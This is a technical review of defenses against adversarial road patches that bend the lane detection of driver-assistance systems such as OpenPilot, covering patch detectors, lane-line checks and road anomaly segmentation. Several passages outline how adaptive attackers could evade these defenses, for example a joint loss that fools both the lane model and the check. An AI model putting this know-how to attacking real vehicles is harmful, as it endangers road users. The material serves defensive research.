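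Jedi looks for patches by their high entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has value i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero for a uniform window and 8 bits when all 256 brightness levels are equally common. Jedi marks the windows with unusually high entropy, completes the patch's outline with an autoencoder, and fills the region from its surroundings. The limits on the Dirty Road Patch keep its entropy low. If half the pixels keep the base colour and the rest spread evenly over the 51 brightness levels above it, the entropy is only 3.8 bits. The grain of real asphalt and camera noise would further reduce the difference in entropy between patch and road.

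**Concentrated saliency.** A saliency map scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the model's output. In an image classifier, a patch tends to concentrate high scores in one compact area, which a defense can cut out. This cue looks weaker for a lane model, because the scores on a clean road should already be concentrated on thin strips of paint, and a patch wider than the lane can spread its influence over a large area.

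**Strong internal activations.** Rossolini and colleagues designed Zmask and tested it on driving-scene segmentation. It compares the activations inside the main network with their usual range on clean images, and masks the part of the image where they stay far above that range across several layers. This cue depends on the patch's effect on the network, not its colour or texture, so a dull patch is not automatically harder to detect. Zmask needs new reference values for each lane model.

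Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a segmentation network on images with patches to label each pixel as patch or not. It then extends the rough outline to a full square and paints the square black. NAPGuard instead trains an object detector to draw a box with a confidence score around each patch, with special attention to natural-looking ones. How well both methods work depends on the patches in their training data. SAC's square would also fit badly around a long road patch.

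NutNet uses an autoencoder trained only on clean images. NutNet treats the parts of an image that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly as patches and masks them.

PAD looks for regions that don't belong in the image and needs no training on patches. It scores how little each region has in common with its neighbours and how differently the region changes when the image is recompressed. Segment Anything (SAM), a general segmentation model, supplies exact object outlines, and PAD blackens the objects with high scores. A patch pasted in digitally may have a different compression history from the photograph around it, but a printed patch passes through the same camera as the road, so the recompression score should be a weaker cue for printed patches.

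**Reasoning in language.** SATED, which Jing, Wang and colleagues describe in *False Positives Matter* (2026), uses three ready-made models without further training:

1. Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, receives the picture with a prompt describing adversarial patches. They are limited in area, serve to mislead a model, and differ in content and style from their surroundings.
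2. The model scans the picture, checks whether each candidate fits the scene, and reconsiders those that do.
3. It outputs boxes and points for the remaining candidates, a written explanation and an instruction for repainting.
4. SAM 2 turns the boxes into an exact mask, and an image generator repaints the area.

The Dirty Road Patch matches that description poorly because it is not small and it looks like a dusty repair, which fits a road. The check that stops SATED from removing faces and shop windows might therefore stop it from removing the patch as well.

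A detector can also classify a whole frame as clean or patched without locating the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) does this by feeding features from an image network to a conventional classifier. The best combination of network and classifier was at least 99% accurate on one photo collection when the test patches had also appeared in training. A different network did better on unfamiliar patches. A car could use this kind of detector only to reject the whole frame.

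### Tests on people and on driving footage

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods, placed them on people in ordinary photographs, and ran 11 object detectors with and without each defense. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The last column gives the score for the worst combination of patch and object detector.

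| Defense | What it looks for | Average precision, mean | Average precision, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | not reported |
| NutNet | Poor reconstruction | 77 | 56 |
| PAD | Regions that don't belong | 76 | 41 |
| NAPGuard | Learned boxes | 76 | 47 |
| LGS | Sharp local changes | 72 | 30 |
| SAC | Learned outlines | 61 | 21 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 59 | 19 |
| Zmask | Strong internal activations | 57 | 6 |

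Every defense helped on average, and LGS, which dates from 2019 and needs no training, beat several newer ones. How accurately a defense located the patch was a poor predictor of how well it protected the object detectors. NAPGuard's boxes matched the patches best, but NutNet gave more protection despite locating them only moderately well. Zheng and colleagues also found that larger patches were easier to detect, but that the defenses were less effective at preserving the detection of people against them. Both effects matter for a patch that fills a third of the frame.

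Natural-looking patches were much harder to find. On two attacks of this kind, SAC's outlines overlapped the true patches by only 0.1% and 1.3%, so it had almost no effect. Those patches were also weak. Without any defense, the object detectors still scored above 70 on them, compared with 34 to 44 on three conspicuous attacks. The Dirty Road Patch loses far less effectiveness when disguised, since even its faintest version rarely failed.

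Many researchers had thought that defenses miss natural patches more often than conspicuous ones because the two differ in fine, high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in that detail and concluded that defenses miss natural patches because these patches differ greatly from the training data. Retraining on their own collection supported this conclusion. On a patch design absent from the training data, average precision rose from 4 to 71 for SAC, but only from 18 to 22 for a similar defense called Adyolo. Training on many kinds of road patch might therefore help a road detector, but the gain on an unfamiliar design could be large or very small.

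When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels, several defenses overtook PAD, which often mistook people for patches.

Patch detectors did worse on driving footage. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, put patches on pedestrians in four driving datasets. NAPGuard's average precision at finding the patches was 99 on a standard set of photographs of people but between 43 and 58 on the driving data. PAD often missed the patch or marked only part of it, and it sometimes marked buildings behind the pedestrian instead. An attack counted as successful if at least one pedestrian disappeared completely from the object detector's output. PAD raised the success rate on two of the driving datasets, in one case from 38% to 51%, and lowered it by only three to six percentage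 points on the other two.

Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to small objects, and pedestrians in driving footage often look small because they are far away. That cause wouldn't apply to a road patch close to the car, which looks large. A defense tuned on photographs of people would still be affected by the change of scenery, because those photographs show few road repairs, shadows or tar seams.

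The closest test to lane segmentation is by Jing and colleagues, who attacked a segmentation network on Cityscapes street scenes with patches of random-looking noise. SAC, Jedi, PAD, NutNet and SATED found every patch. But in at least 98% of the images, Jedi, PAD and NutNet also flagged a clean area more than a tenth as large as the part of the patch they had found. SAC did so in 33% of the images and SATED in none.

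These errors can reduce accuracy more than the attack does. With the smaller patch, 150 by 300 pixels, and no defense, the network's overlap score (mIoU) was 55.4%. Jedi lowered it to 51.7% and NutNet to 52.3%, PAD barely changed it, and SAC raised it to 58.5% and SATED to 62.0%. The patches in this test were conspicuous noise, the easiest kind to see, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how reliably a patch made of grey stains would be detected.

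### Road texture made to order

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can keep producing new road patches, which could undermine a patch detector trained on known ones. The attack, AdvRoad, uses a printed 2 by 4 m poster that lies on the road and makes a camera-based 3D object detector report a vehicle that isn't there.

The attack uses more than 2,000 poster-sized pieces of road surface cut from drone photographs. A generator network learned to turn random numbers into posters that a second network would classify as real road surface and that would make the object detector report a vehicle at the poster's position. For a particular road, the attacker keeps the generator fixed and searches for the random numbers that give the strongest poster.

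With posters 7 to 10 m ahead, AdvRoad succeeded in 37% to 63% of attempts across six object detectors. An attempt succeeds if the detector reports a false vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre. An earlier, garish poster from the same group reached 91% on one of those detectors, compared with 63% for AdvRoad, so making the poster look like road lowers the success rate. Removing that requirement raised AdvRoad's rate to 80%, but the posters then all looked much alike.

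AdvRoad's disguised posters succeeded more often than the garish poster once a defense was in place. Wang and colleagues trained a small segmentation network to outline posters and hid whatever it marked, which reduced the garish poster's success rate from 91% to 20% and AdvRoad's from 63% to 32%. They also retrained the object detector on images containing the posters. The garish poster then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but AdvRoad succeeded about 20% of the time because each new poster differs from the ones in the training data.

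Printed posters worked less reliably. A custom 3D detector reported the false vehicle in 49% of frames in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. Wang and colleagues found that accurate colour matters more for a camouflaged poster than for a vivid one.

AdvRoad's success rates can't be applied to lane attacks, because creating a false vehicle at one spot is a different goal from bending the perceived lane over many frames. But an attacker could probably reuse its method of producing textures by replacing the vehicle objective with the lane-bending one from the Dirty Road Patch. A detector trained on earlier patches would then face new ones.

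### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the figures above come from attacks that did not account for the defense. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed SAC. Adding a term that rewards smooth patches let the attacks bypass LGS too, since a patch doesn't need sharp edges. DIFFender, which uses an image generator to locate and repaint patches, was harder to attack than NutNet because its random steps make the attack harder to optimize.

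Jedi and Zmask held up better, and their advantage may last because evading them weakened the patches. An attacker has to lower the patch's entropy to evade Jedi, or the model's internal activations to evade Zmask. Jedi's advantage is doubtful for lane models, because the Dirty Road Patch already has low entropy and still works. Zmask's cue is more plausible for these models, though Zmask had the lowest average protection in the benchmark table.

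PAD remained largely effective, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its reliance on SAM, a large model that makes useful gradients hard to obtain. This kind of resistance is fragile because an attacker can often optimize a substitute, as Sato and colleagues did for OpenPilot's steering controller. Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack had almost no effect on SATED, but they give no figures and don't describe the attack.

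Certified defenses don't have this weakness within their threat model, but they perform worse in ordinary tests. Against one known attack on a single object detector, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69 in the benchmark, while NutNet reached 87.

### Taking the patch out and keeping the lane

Zheng and colleagues found that filling a detected patch with black usually works for pedestrians, because the rest of the body remains visible. On the road, even if a detector outlined the patch perfectly, black fill would remove most of the lane markings along with the attack.

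Repainting looks more promising. Repainting with an image generator scored between 1.5 and 13 points higher than black fill in tests by Jing and colleagues on five pedestrian attacks. But in those tests the new background only had to avoid disturbing the detection of a person, whereas a lane model would steer by the repainted content itself. The generator would have to draw up to 36 m of lane lines in the right place, guided by the road beyond the patch and perhaps a short strip in front of it. It might do this well on a straight highway. On a bend it could draw a convincing lane that leads off the road, which is arguably worse than black fill, because black fill could at least lower the lane model's confidence.

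Because attackers disguise the patch by redrawing the real lane lines on it, a defense could repair the image more gently by keeping the paint and replacing only the surface around it with plain grey. This would preserve everything the car needs, but deciding which marks are paint is difficult. A brightness rule would suit the patches that Sato and colleagues tested, but worn or shaded paint can be darker than a fresh stain in the sun. An attacker who knew the rule could also brighten the pattern, though this would make it more conspicuous.

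Another risk is that the defense removes only part of a patch. Jing and colleagues count a patch as found once the mask covers half of it, and on average their mask covered 87% to 92% of the patches it found in the pedestrian tests. The eight-strip version of the Dirty Road Patch shows that half a road patch can be enough for an attack, although the attackers had chosen and optimized those strips. An inpainting model also fills the hole using the pixels at its edge, which include the leftover pieces of the patch, so the attacker could try to influence the repair as well.

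A single missed frame does little harm, but a detector that misses a patch in one frame will often miss it in the next, because the patch looks much the same in both.

Erasing flagged regions also gives an attacker an easier method. A sheet of busy texture laid over the lane lines could make the defense remove the real lines, even if the texture was not optimized against the lane model.

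## A check on each detected lane line

After a lane model outputs its lines, a defense can check whether the image along each one looks like a lane marking. This is a narrower task than searching the whole image for something suspicious, as a patch detector must. Xu and colleagues built such a check in 2021 and tested it on a lane segmentation model, a rare case of a patch defense with results on lanes.

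They separate detection, which must find an unknown number of lines in a changing scene, from verification, which only classifies a given line as real or fake. Verification is much easier, so a small separate network can do it, and engineers can retrain that network after a new attack without changing the lane model. Jackson and colleagues' lane monitor also relies on the fact that checking an answer takes less work than finding one.

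The check throws out fake lines before the car steers by them, but it does not recover the true lane. Xu and colleagues leave open what the car should do next.

### Straightening the line

For every line that the lane model reports, the software does the following:

1. It fits a cubic polynomial to the line's points by least squares.
2. At each pixel along the curve, it uses the slope to work out the curve's direction and takes a short row of pixels across it.
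3. It turns these rows horizontal, stacks them into a strip and resizes the strip to 128 by 40 pixels.
4. A small neural network labels the strip real or fake.

In the strip, the detected line always runs straight down the middle, however the road bends. If the lane model put the line on paint, the strip shows a bright stripe or a row of dashes down the centre. Otherwise, it shows bare asphalt, or a stripe that starts in the centre and drifts to one side. Without the straightening, the network would have to learn what a line looks like at every slope and curvature.

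The network has two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the strip, and one linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the results. With the filter sizes that Xu and colleagues give, the linear layer combines results from 56 separate blocks of 9 by 9 pixels. This is about as small as a useful network can be for this task, since the purely linear model they tried missed 88% to 97% of fake lines.

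No collection of fake lane lines existed, so the researchers made their own from TuSimple, a standard set of highway images with labelled lanes. The real strips follow the labelled lines, and the fake ones follow curves that start on a real line and drift away from it with distance, much like the bend the Dirty Road Patch produces. The researchers also trained the network on strips altered to fool it, and penalized it more for accepting a fake line than for rejecting a real one.

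### Results on LaneNet

The lane model in the tests was LaneNet, which outputs pixel masks, on 2,782 TuSimple test images scaled to 512 by 288 pixels. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker one of three powers:

- a faint change to any pixel in the image, by at most 8/255 of the brightness range
- a square patch of 100 by 100 pixels with any content, centred on the fake line that the attacker wants
- the same patch shrunk with distance, to imitate a square about 3 feet wide lying on the road

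Xu and colleagues set the check's threshold to reject 5% of true lines in a validation set. On the test images, it rejected 3.9% to 5.3% of true lines (the false alarm rate). It missed 3.9% of the fake lines caused by faint changes, 0.5% of those caused by fixed-size patches and 1.7% of those caused by variable-size patches. Against adaptive attacks, which are also designed to fool the check, the miss rate rose to 9.8% for faint changes and 2.3% for variable-size patches, and stayed at 0.5% for fixed-size patches.

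A car runs the check on every line in every frame, so a false alarm rate of even a few percent per line quickly produces many false alarms. A stricter limit on false alarms lets more fake lines through. The table gives the share of fake lines missed under adaptive attack.

| True lines rejected | Faint changes | Fixed-size patch | Variable-size patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
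| 2% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The check took only about 3 milliseconds per frame on the researchers' machine and lowered the whole system's speed by about 10%, from 29.8 to 27 frames a second.

### Which line the patch tests checked

The patch results are weaker evidence than they look because the patches mostly failed to create the fake lines. Xu and colleagues used overlap (IoU) to measure how closely LaneNet's output matched the attacker's target, where 1 is a perfect match. Faint changes to the whole image scored 0.72. The fixed-size patch scored 0.205 and the variable-size patch 0.082, because LaneNet's output changed only near the patch.

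To make the patch attack more stable, the researchers then cut the strip along the attacker's target curve instead of a curve fitted to LaneNet's output. Outside the patch, that strip would show mostly ordinary road with no line, much like the fake strips in the training set. So the check was mostly rejecting lines that LaneNet had not drawn. The headline 98% detection rate for patches therefore deserves little weight, because a patch that actually bent the detected lane could produce quite different strips.

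The test with faint changes is more informative because the attacker controlled LaneNet's whole output in that test. Nobody can print such a change on a road, but as with a lane-wide patch, the attacker can alter every pixel of the strip. At a 1% false alarm rate per line, the check missed half of the fake lines, even though the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The Dirty Road Patch changes pixels by up to about a fifth of that range.

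### An attack on both networks at once

The adaptive attack had two stages. The attacker first altered the image until LaneNet reported the fake line, then cut out the strip along that line, altered the strip until it passed the check, and pasted it back into the image. The second stage does not account for LaneNet's output, so it can undo some of the first stage's effect on LaneNet.

Xu and colleagues tested for this by repeating the two stages up to four times with faint changes. The check then missed 4.4% of fake lines, down from 9.8% after a single pass. An attacker who keeps the best result so far can't do worse by trying longer, so this drop suggests that the attack searched poorly, and it is weak evidence of the check's strength.

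They used two stages because they could not compute gradients through the straightening step, and they name a differentiable attack as future work. The obstacle looks surmountable. An attacker who chooses the fake curve in advance also knows where the strip will lie, and each strip pixel is then a fixed combination of image pixels. The attacker can minimize

L = L_lane(x′) + λ·L_check(S(x′)),

where x′ is the altered image, L_lane measures how far the lane model's output is from the chosen curve, S(x′) is the strip along that curve, L_check measures how fake the strip looks to the check, and λ balances the two goals. Sato and colleagues already built a differentiable version of the curve fit for their own attack, so even a curve that moves during the optimization need not stop the attacker. Nobody appears to have run a joint attack on this check.

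Attacking with a printed patch would be harder than with these digital ones, because the patch has to bend the detected lane and pass the check in frame after frame as the view changes. Xu and colleagues judged every image separately, so they did not measure how hard it is to sustain an attack across frames.

### When the patch covers the strip

The test patches were far smaller in metres than the Dirty Road Patch. The difference in pixels is smaller at first, but the square test patch is only a fifth as wide as the image, so it usually touches one lane line. The Dirty Road Patch contains both lines and soon grows to a third of the frame.

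The same geometry determines how much of the strip a patch covers. On the EON, a line 1.8 m to the side of the camera comes into view about 2.8 m ahead. With the 36 m patch starting at 7 m, roughly 77 of the strip's 128 rows show clean road in front of the patch, 43 show the patch, and 8 show the road beyond it. A bent line starts close to the real one, so the clean rows near the car would contain real paint in about the right place. Nearly all the rows that could reveal the bend lie inside the patch. Four or five frames later, the patch covers more than 90% of the strip.

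An attacker who controls the whole strip can make it identical to a real line's strip, and no classifier that looks only at the strip could tell them apart. Plain white lines painted across the road would produce such a strip, although Sato and colleagues needed 36 m of them to push the car out of its lane even half the time.

The check is useful against the Dirty Road Patch because of how the patch is disguised. The attackers keep the pattern darker than lane paint and redraw the real lines, so a strip along the bent line should show grey stains in the middle and real paint leaving at the side. To evade the check, the attackers would need stains that bend the detected lane and also look like lane markings. Stains that resemble faded dashes might work, because the check has to tolerate faint and broken markings if it is to accept worn paint on real roads.

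Jackson and colleagues require evidence that a faulty or malicious controller can't forge, so in their design the sensor signs its data. This protects against tampering inside the car but not against a road patch, which changes the scene before the camera records it and so leaves the signature valid. Their check that the two lane lines are parallel would not help much either if the patch bends both lines the same way.

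### How large a bend can pass

A detected line that is only slightly off the real paint may also pass, because the stripe stays near the middle of the strip. But a car that follows the detected lane closely leaves a highway lane only if the detected centre is at some point about 0.735 m from the true centre. If both detected lines shift equally, each is then about five line widths from the paint, assuming lines 15 cm wide. On a local road, a shift of two line widths is enough for the car to leave its lane.

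A check that reliably rejected any line more than 25 cm from the paint would therefore make the remaining bends mostly harmless, apart from overshoot in the steering. Xu and colleagues do not report how the misses depend on the distance between the fake line and the real one, so it is unknown whether their check comes close to this. The strip also contains little evidence where a bend is largest, since on the EON all the road beyond 20 m would occupy about 18 of the strip's 128 rows.

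Some systems steer by more than lane lines. OpenPilot also predicts a driving path, and a patch could bend that path without changing either detected lane line. The check doesn't work on the path because no paint marks it on the road.

Xu and colleagues point out that the check should work with any model that outputs lines, but they tested it only with LaneNet. Sato and Chen found that the same kind of patch affected four types of lane model to very different degrees, so the miss rates could well differ between models too.

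### Work since 2021

Few later defenses have used this idea. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on the safety of robots, vehicles and similar systems, lists only two defenses for lane detection. One is this check, which examines the model's output, and the other is adversarial training, which trains the lane model on attacked images.

Recent work has mostly followed that second route. *Securing the Lane* (2025) tested defenses against patches on four networks in a driving simulator. Adversarial training and added random noise made attacks succeed much less often without lowering accuracy, while blurring worked less well. The noise result conflicts with the OpenPilot tests by Sato and colleagues, in which enough noise to help against attacks also disrupted normal driving. *A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection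 under AI safety consideration* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a filter that cleans the image block by block. On the CULane dataset, its detection accuracy was 27.3% higher on average than that of undefended models. Neither paper's defenses check individual lane lines.

A different kind of check compares the lane lines with something other than the camera image. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), the car navigates by a position estimate from several sensors and checks that estimate against the lane lines. A road patch can influence the steering only after the two disagree by 0.7 m, which triggers an alarm. The researchers averaged the lane errors from the 40 attack traces of the Dirty Road Patch study and replayed them in recorded drives, starting from that disagreement. The car never straddled a lane line.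 But an average hides the strongest attacks, and ordinary cars with lane centering usually lack such a precise second source of position.

Bright lines that are not paint are harder for a strip check to reject. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that needs no patch. A slotted canopy or fence on private land casts a shadow on the road with bright stripes of sunlight inside it. The stripes fooled three lane models, and in a closed-site test a car running OpenPilot followed them out of its lane into cardboard barriers. A strip along such a stripe would show a straight bright band on dark road, so a check trained on drifting curves would probably accept it, though nobody has tested this.

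JPEG compression, even at its strongest setting, removed only 39% to 45% of the false lines created by the sunlight attack, and adding noise or blurring the image removed almost none. Tracking the lines from frame to frame with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each line should appear next, kept out 58.5% to 68.0%.

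## Road anomaly segmentation as a patch detector

Anomaly segmentation covers the whole image, whereas a check on detected lane lines examines only the strips where the lane model has placed a line. It marks pixels that do not fit any class the segmentation model learned in training, so in principle it could flag a kind of road patch that no engineer has seen. Researchers developed it to find lost cargo, animals and other objects that street-scene datasets leave out, and it now finds them reliably. A flat patch that looks like asphalt is much harder to detect, and there appear to be no published experiments with one.

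### How a pixel gets its score

Most methods start from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, whose 19 classes include road, sidewalk, car and person. For every pixel the network outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest anomaly score for a pixel z is

s(z) = 1 − (largest softmax probability at z),

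which is high when no class stands out. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores how large they are overall. Two other scores take this into account: the negative of the largest logit, and the energy, −log Σ exp(f_c), where f_c is the logit of class c. The table shows invented values for a network with three classes. In every score column, a higher number means a stranger pixel.

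| Pixel | Logits (road, sidewalk, car) | 1 − largest softmax | Negative largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 12, 6, 5 | 0.003 | −12 | −12.0 |
| Cardboard box | 4, 3.5, 3 | 0.49 | −4 | −4.7 |
| Tarpaulin | 4, −2, −3 | 0.003 | −4 | −4.0 |

The softmax score misses the tarpaulin because the road logit exceeds the other classes' logits by the same margins as on asphalt. The other two scores detect it because the road logit itself is low.

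Newer networks propose regions, or masks, and give each mask its own class probabilities. A pixel's evidence for a class is the mask's value at that pixel times the mask's probability for the class, summed over all masks. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", gives a pixel a high anomaly score when every class has little evidence there. Mask2Anomaly, a related method, sets the score to one minus the strongest class evidence. If a single mask has a value of 0.98 at a pixel and a 97% probability of being road, the evidence is 0.95 and the score is 0.05. If the mask has a value of 0.1 and an 80% probability of being road, the score is 0.92.

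Another family of methods redraws the scene and looks for differences from the original image. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), Lis, Nakka and colleagues used a generator network to redraw the photograph from its segmentation labels alone. An unknown object gets wrong labels, so the redrawn picture looks different there. A second network, the discrepancy network, identifies which differences matter. The researchers trained it without any unknown objects by randomly swapping the labels of known ones. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes a version for roads that repaints each piece of the surface from its surroundings. Road markings and fine texture also come out wrong, so this version needs a discrepancy network trained to ignore those errors.

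The most recent approach, *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), scores each part of an image by how uncommon it is. General-purpose image networks turn the image into a grid of feature vectors. Other networks, trained on Cityscapes, estimate how probable each vector is for each known class, and improbable vectors get high anomaly scores. SAM 3, a version of Segment Anything that accepts text as well as points, then outlines objects, and the method averages the scores within each one.

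### What the benchmarks count as an anomaly

Researchers compare these methods on a few public image collections. Lost and Found shows small items such as toys and cargo on German streets. Fishyscapes combines relabelled pictures from Lost and Found with street scenes that contain digitally inserted objects. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, added two tracks with secret test labels:

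- AnomalyTrack has 100 photographs from the web with 26 kinds of object that do not belong to any Cityscapes class, anywhere in the picture.
- ObstacleTrack has 327 photographs from Germany and Switzerland with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Only the road area counts.

On ObstacleTrack, the label "not obstacle" covers the whole drivable area, and Chan and colleagues explicitly include parts of the road that look different from the rest. Stains, asphalt repairs and adversarial road patches therefore all count as normal road, and a method that flagged them would lose points.

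The main measure is average precision over pixels, which is high when anomalous pixels score above normal ones. The second is the per-pixel false alarm rate, the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. The first three rows of the table come from Chan and colleagues and the rest from Delić and colleagues. Maximized entropy retrains the segmentation network to make uncertain predictions on objects cut from everyday photographs, and UNO combines uncertainty with an extra output for unknown objects.

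| Method | ObstacleTrack, average precision | ObstacleTrack, false alarms (pixels) | AnomalyTrack, average precision | AnomalyTrack, false alarms (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax | 15.7 | 16.6% | 28.0 | 72.0% |
| Road repainting | 52.6 | 47.1% | – | – |
| Maximized entropy | 85.1 | 0.8% | 85.5 | 15.0% |
| UNO | 93.2 | 0.2% | 96.3 | 2.0% |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.1% | 94.5 | 4.6% |
| SAFe | 95.5 | 0.04% | 95.9 | 4.1% |

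The ObstacleTrack images are 1920 by 1080 pixels, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets. Road without obstacles makes up about 39% of their pixels, so a false alarm rate of 0.04% is about 320 pixels per image. On Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.27% of pixels for the inserted objects, and 93.1 and 0.06% for the Lost and Found images.

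These scores somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because large objects account for most of the pixels counted. When SAFe had to outline each obstacle separately, its average precision was 41.7. On ISSU, a larger and newer benchmark, SAFe trained on Cityscapes reached 85.8 for obstacles on the road in video frames, but only 28.7 for anomalies anywhere in the scene.

### Why a flat patch would probably pass

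These scores usually come from a separate segmentation network, not the lane model under attack. A network trained on Cityscapes would probably label grey stains on asphalt correctly as road, perhaps with slightly lower confidence. The method of Lis and colleagues looks for wrong labels, so it would not flag the stains.

Some recent progress on the benchmarks has also come from deliberately ignoring flat things. After scoring the image, SAFe prompts SAM 3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and gives every pixel in those regions the lowest score in the image. Delić and colleagues illustrate this step with a drawing on the road surface, which gets a high score before the step removes it.

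The high score before the removal in that example is encouraging for patch detection. It suggests that the underlying features respond to unusual content on a flat road, although a drawing is more conspicuous than the Dirty Road Patch. An engineer could leave out the removal step with little loss in average precision. Without it, SAFe's average precision fell from 93.7 to 92.7 on a collection of road anomalies and from 81.3 to 77.2 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes.

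This would cause more false alarms on ordinary asphalt, since cracks, leaves and wet surfaces can raise the score too. For example, an older method, which also models how common image features are, detected 10,972 false objects on ObstacleTrack, or about 34 per picture. Road surfaces vary more in that dataset than in Cityscapes.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses depth to filter out flat regions. It prompts SAM 2 to segment the road with three points near the bottom of the image, two points near the top marked as not road, and a box around the lower 70%. Pixels with low road confidence become candidates. A second network estimates depth from the same image, and the method keeps only candidates whose depth differs enough from that of the surrounding road. This removes lane markings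 and manhole covers, and it would also remove a printed patch, which is just as flat.

Varghese and colleagues warn that a close obstacle can lie under one of the three road points used to prompt SAM 2. Once the car reaches a lane-wide patch, all three points could fall on it, and SAM 2 would then treat the patch as its example of road.

*Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (Noguchi, Ohgushi and Yamanaka, 2024) combines an anomaly score with a score for how much a region looks like an object. This makes detection of unknown obstacles more stable, but it would probably lower the combined score of a stain on asphalt, which hardly looks like an object.

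The Dirty Road Patch is also larger in the image than the obstacles in ObstacleTrack, the largest of which fills 3.7% of its picture. The patch fills 5.3% of the EON's frame at 7 m and about a third of it for most of the attack. The repainting method relies on clean road around each piece it repaints. In the middle of a large patch, the surroundings are patch too, so the repainted piece could reproduce the stains and show no discrepancy.

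Engineers could retrain a method such as maximized entropy with road patches instead of everyday objects, but the resulting patch detector may miss designs unlike those it was trained on.

### Optimizing against the score

An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the attack and minimize

L_lane(x′) + λ · Σ s(z),

where x′ is the patched image, L_lane measures how far the lane model's output is from the bend the attacker wants, the sum runs over the pixels of the patch, and λ balances the two goals. The Dirty Road Patch starts from a base the colour of asphalt, so its anomaly score may be low before the attacker does anything about it. Nobody has measured how much bending power a patch loses when it also has to keep this score low.

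Existing results give little reason to expect anomaly detectors to resist adversarial attacks. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that leading detectors of unfamiliar inputs are highly susceptible to them. Their remedy, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of the input and takes the median. It also uses the spread of those scores, because unfamiliar inputs are less stable under noise. ROSS beat earlier methods by up to 40 points on AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But like other defenses based on random noise, it suits faint changes better than patches.

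Stoica and colleagues defend against attacks that lower the anomaly score to hide a patch and attacks that raise it so that the car distrusts a clean lane. Raising the score takes little skill, since a sheet with a bright picture on it might be enough.

### The nearest tests on patches

*Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) provides direct evidence that adversarial patches can stand out as anomalies, although the patches targeted image classifiers, not lane perception. The method splits an image into segments, fits a statistical distribution to them, and measures each segment's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution, which accounts for how much the values normally vary. Segments on the patch were much farther from the distribution than the rest, so the distances formed two separate groups.

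That distribution comes from the attacked image itself, so the method works only while the patch covers a small part of the image. The Dirty Road Patch soon covers more than half of OpenPilot's model input. The stained asphalt would then dominate the distribution, and the sky or clean roadside might look anomalous.

The closest experiment for flat posters on a road is Wang and colleagues' test of road-like posters, but their defense was a network trained to outline posters, not an anomaly score. They also measured how much each poster changed a scene using LPIPS, which compares an image network's internal features on two pictures. The garish poster scored 0.193 and the road-like ones 0.147, about a quarter less. A method like SAFe also uses internal features, so it would probably have more trouble separating the road-like posters from the road. The comparison is loose because LPIPS needs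 a clean picture of the same scene, which a car doesn't have.

### Uncertainty as a sign of attack

A defense can check whether a network's output looks like that of a network under attack, instead of searching the road for something unusual. Maag and Fischer proposed this for segmentation in *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023). Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) extended the tests to more attacks and to five networks on Cityscapes in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*.

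The method needs only the class probabilities that the network already computes:

1. For every pixel it calculates the entropy of those probabilities, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely.
2. It also calculates one minus the largest probability, and the gap between the two largest.
3. It averages the three measures over the image and adds the average probability of each class, which gives 22 numbers per image for Cityscapes.
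4. A simple classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the image is clean or attacked. In one variant, a small network takes the whole entropy map instead.

The attacks in these tests were FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, ALMA prox, DAG, SSMM and DNNM, which all make slight changes across the image. Some aim only to cause wrong labels, some to produce the segmentation of a different street, and some to remove one class, such as pedestrians. The average detection accuracy was 89.36%. Maag and colleagues describe patch attacks as a separate category and did not test any.

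The accuracy figure is optimistic because it uses whichever threshold worked best. The researchers also report detection at a fixed false alarm rate of 5% of clean images, but at 20 frames a second, that would be about one false alarm a second. They assume that attackers know the segmentation network but not the detector, so they test no adaptive attacks.

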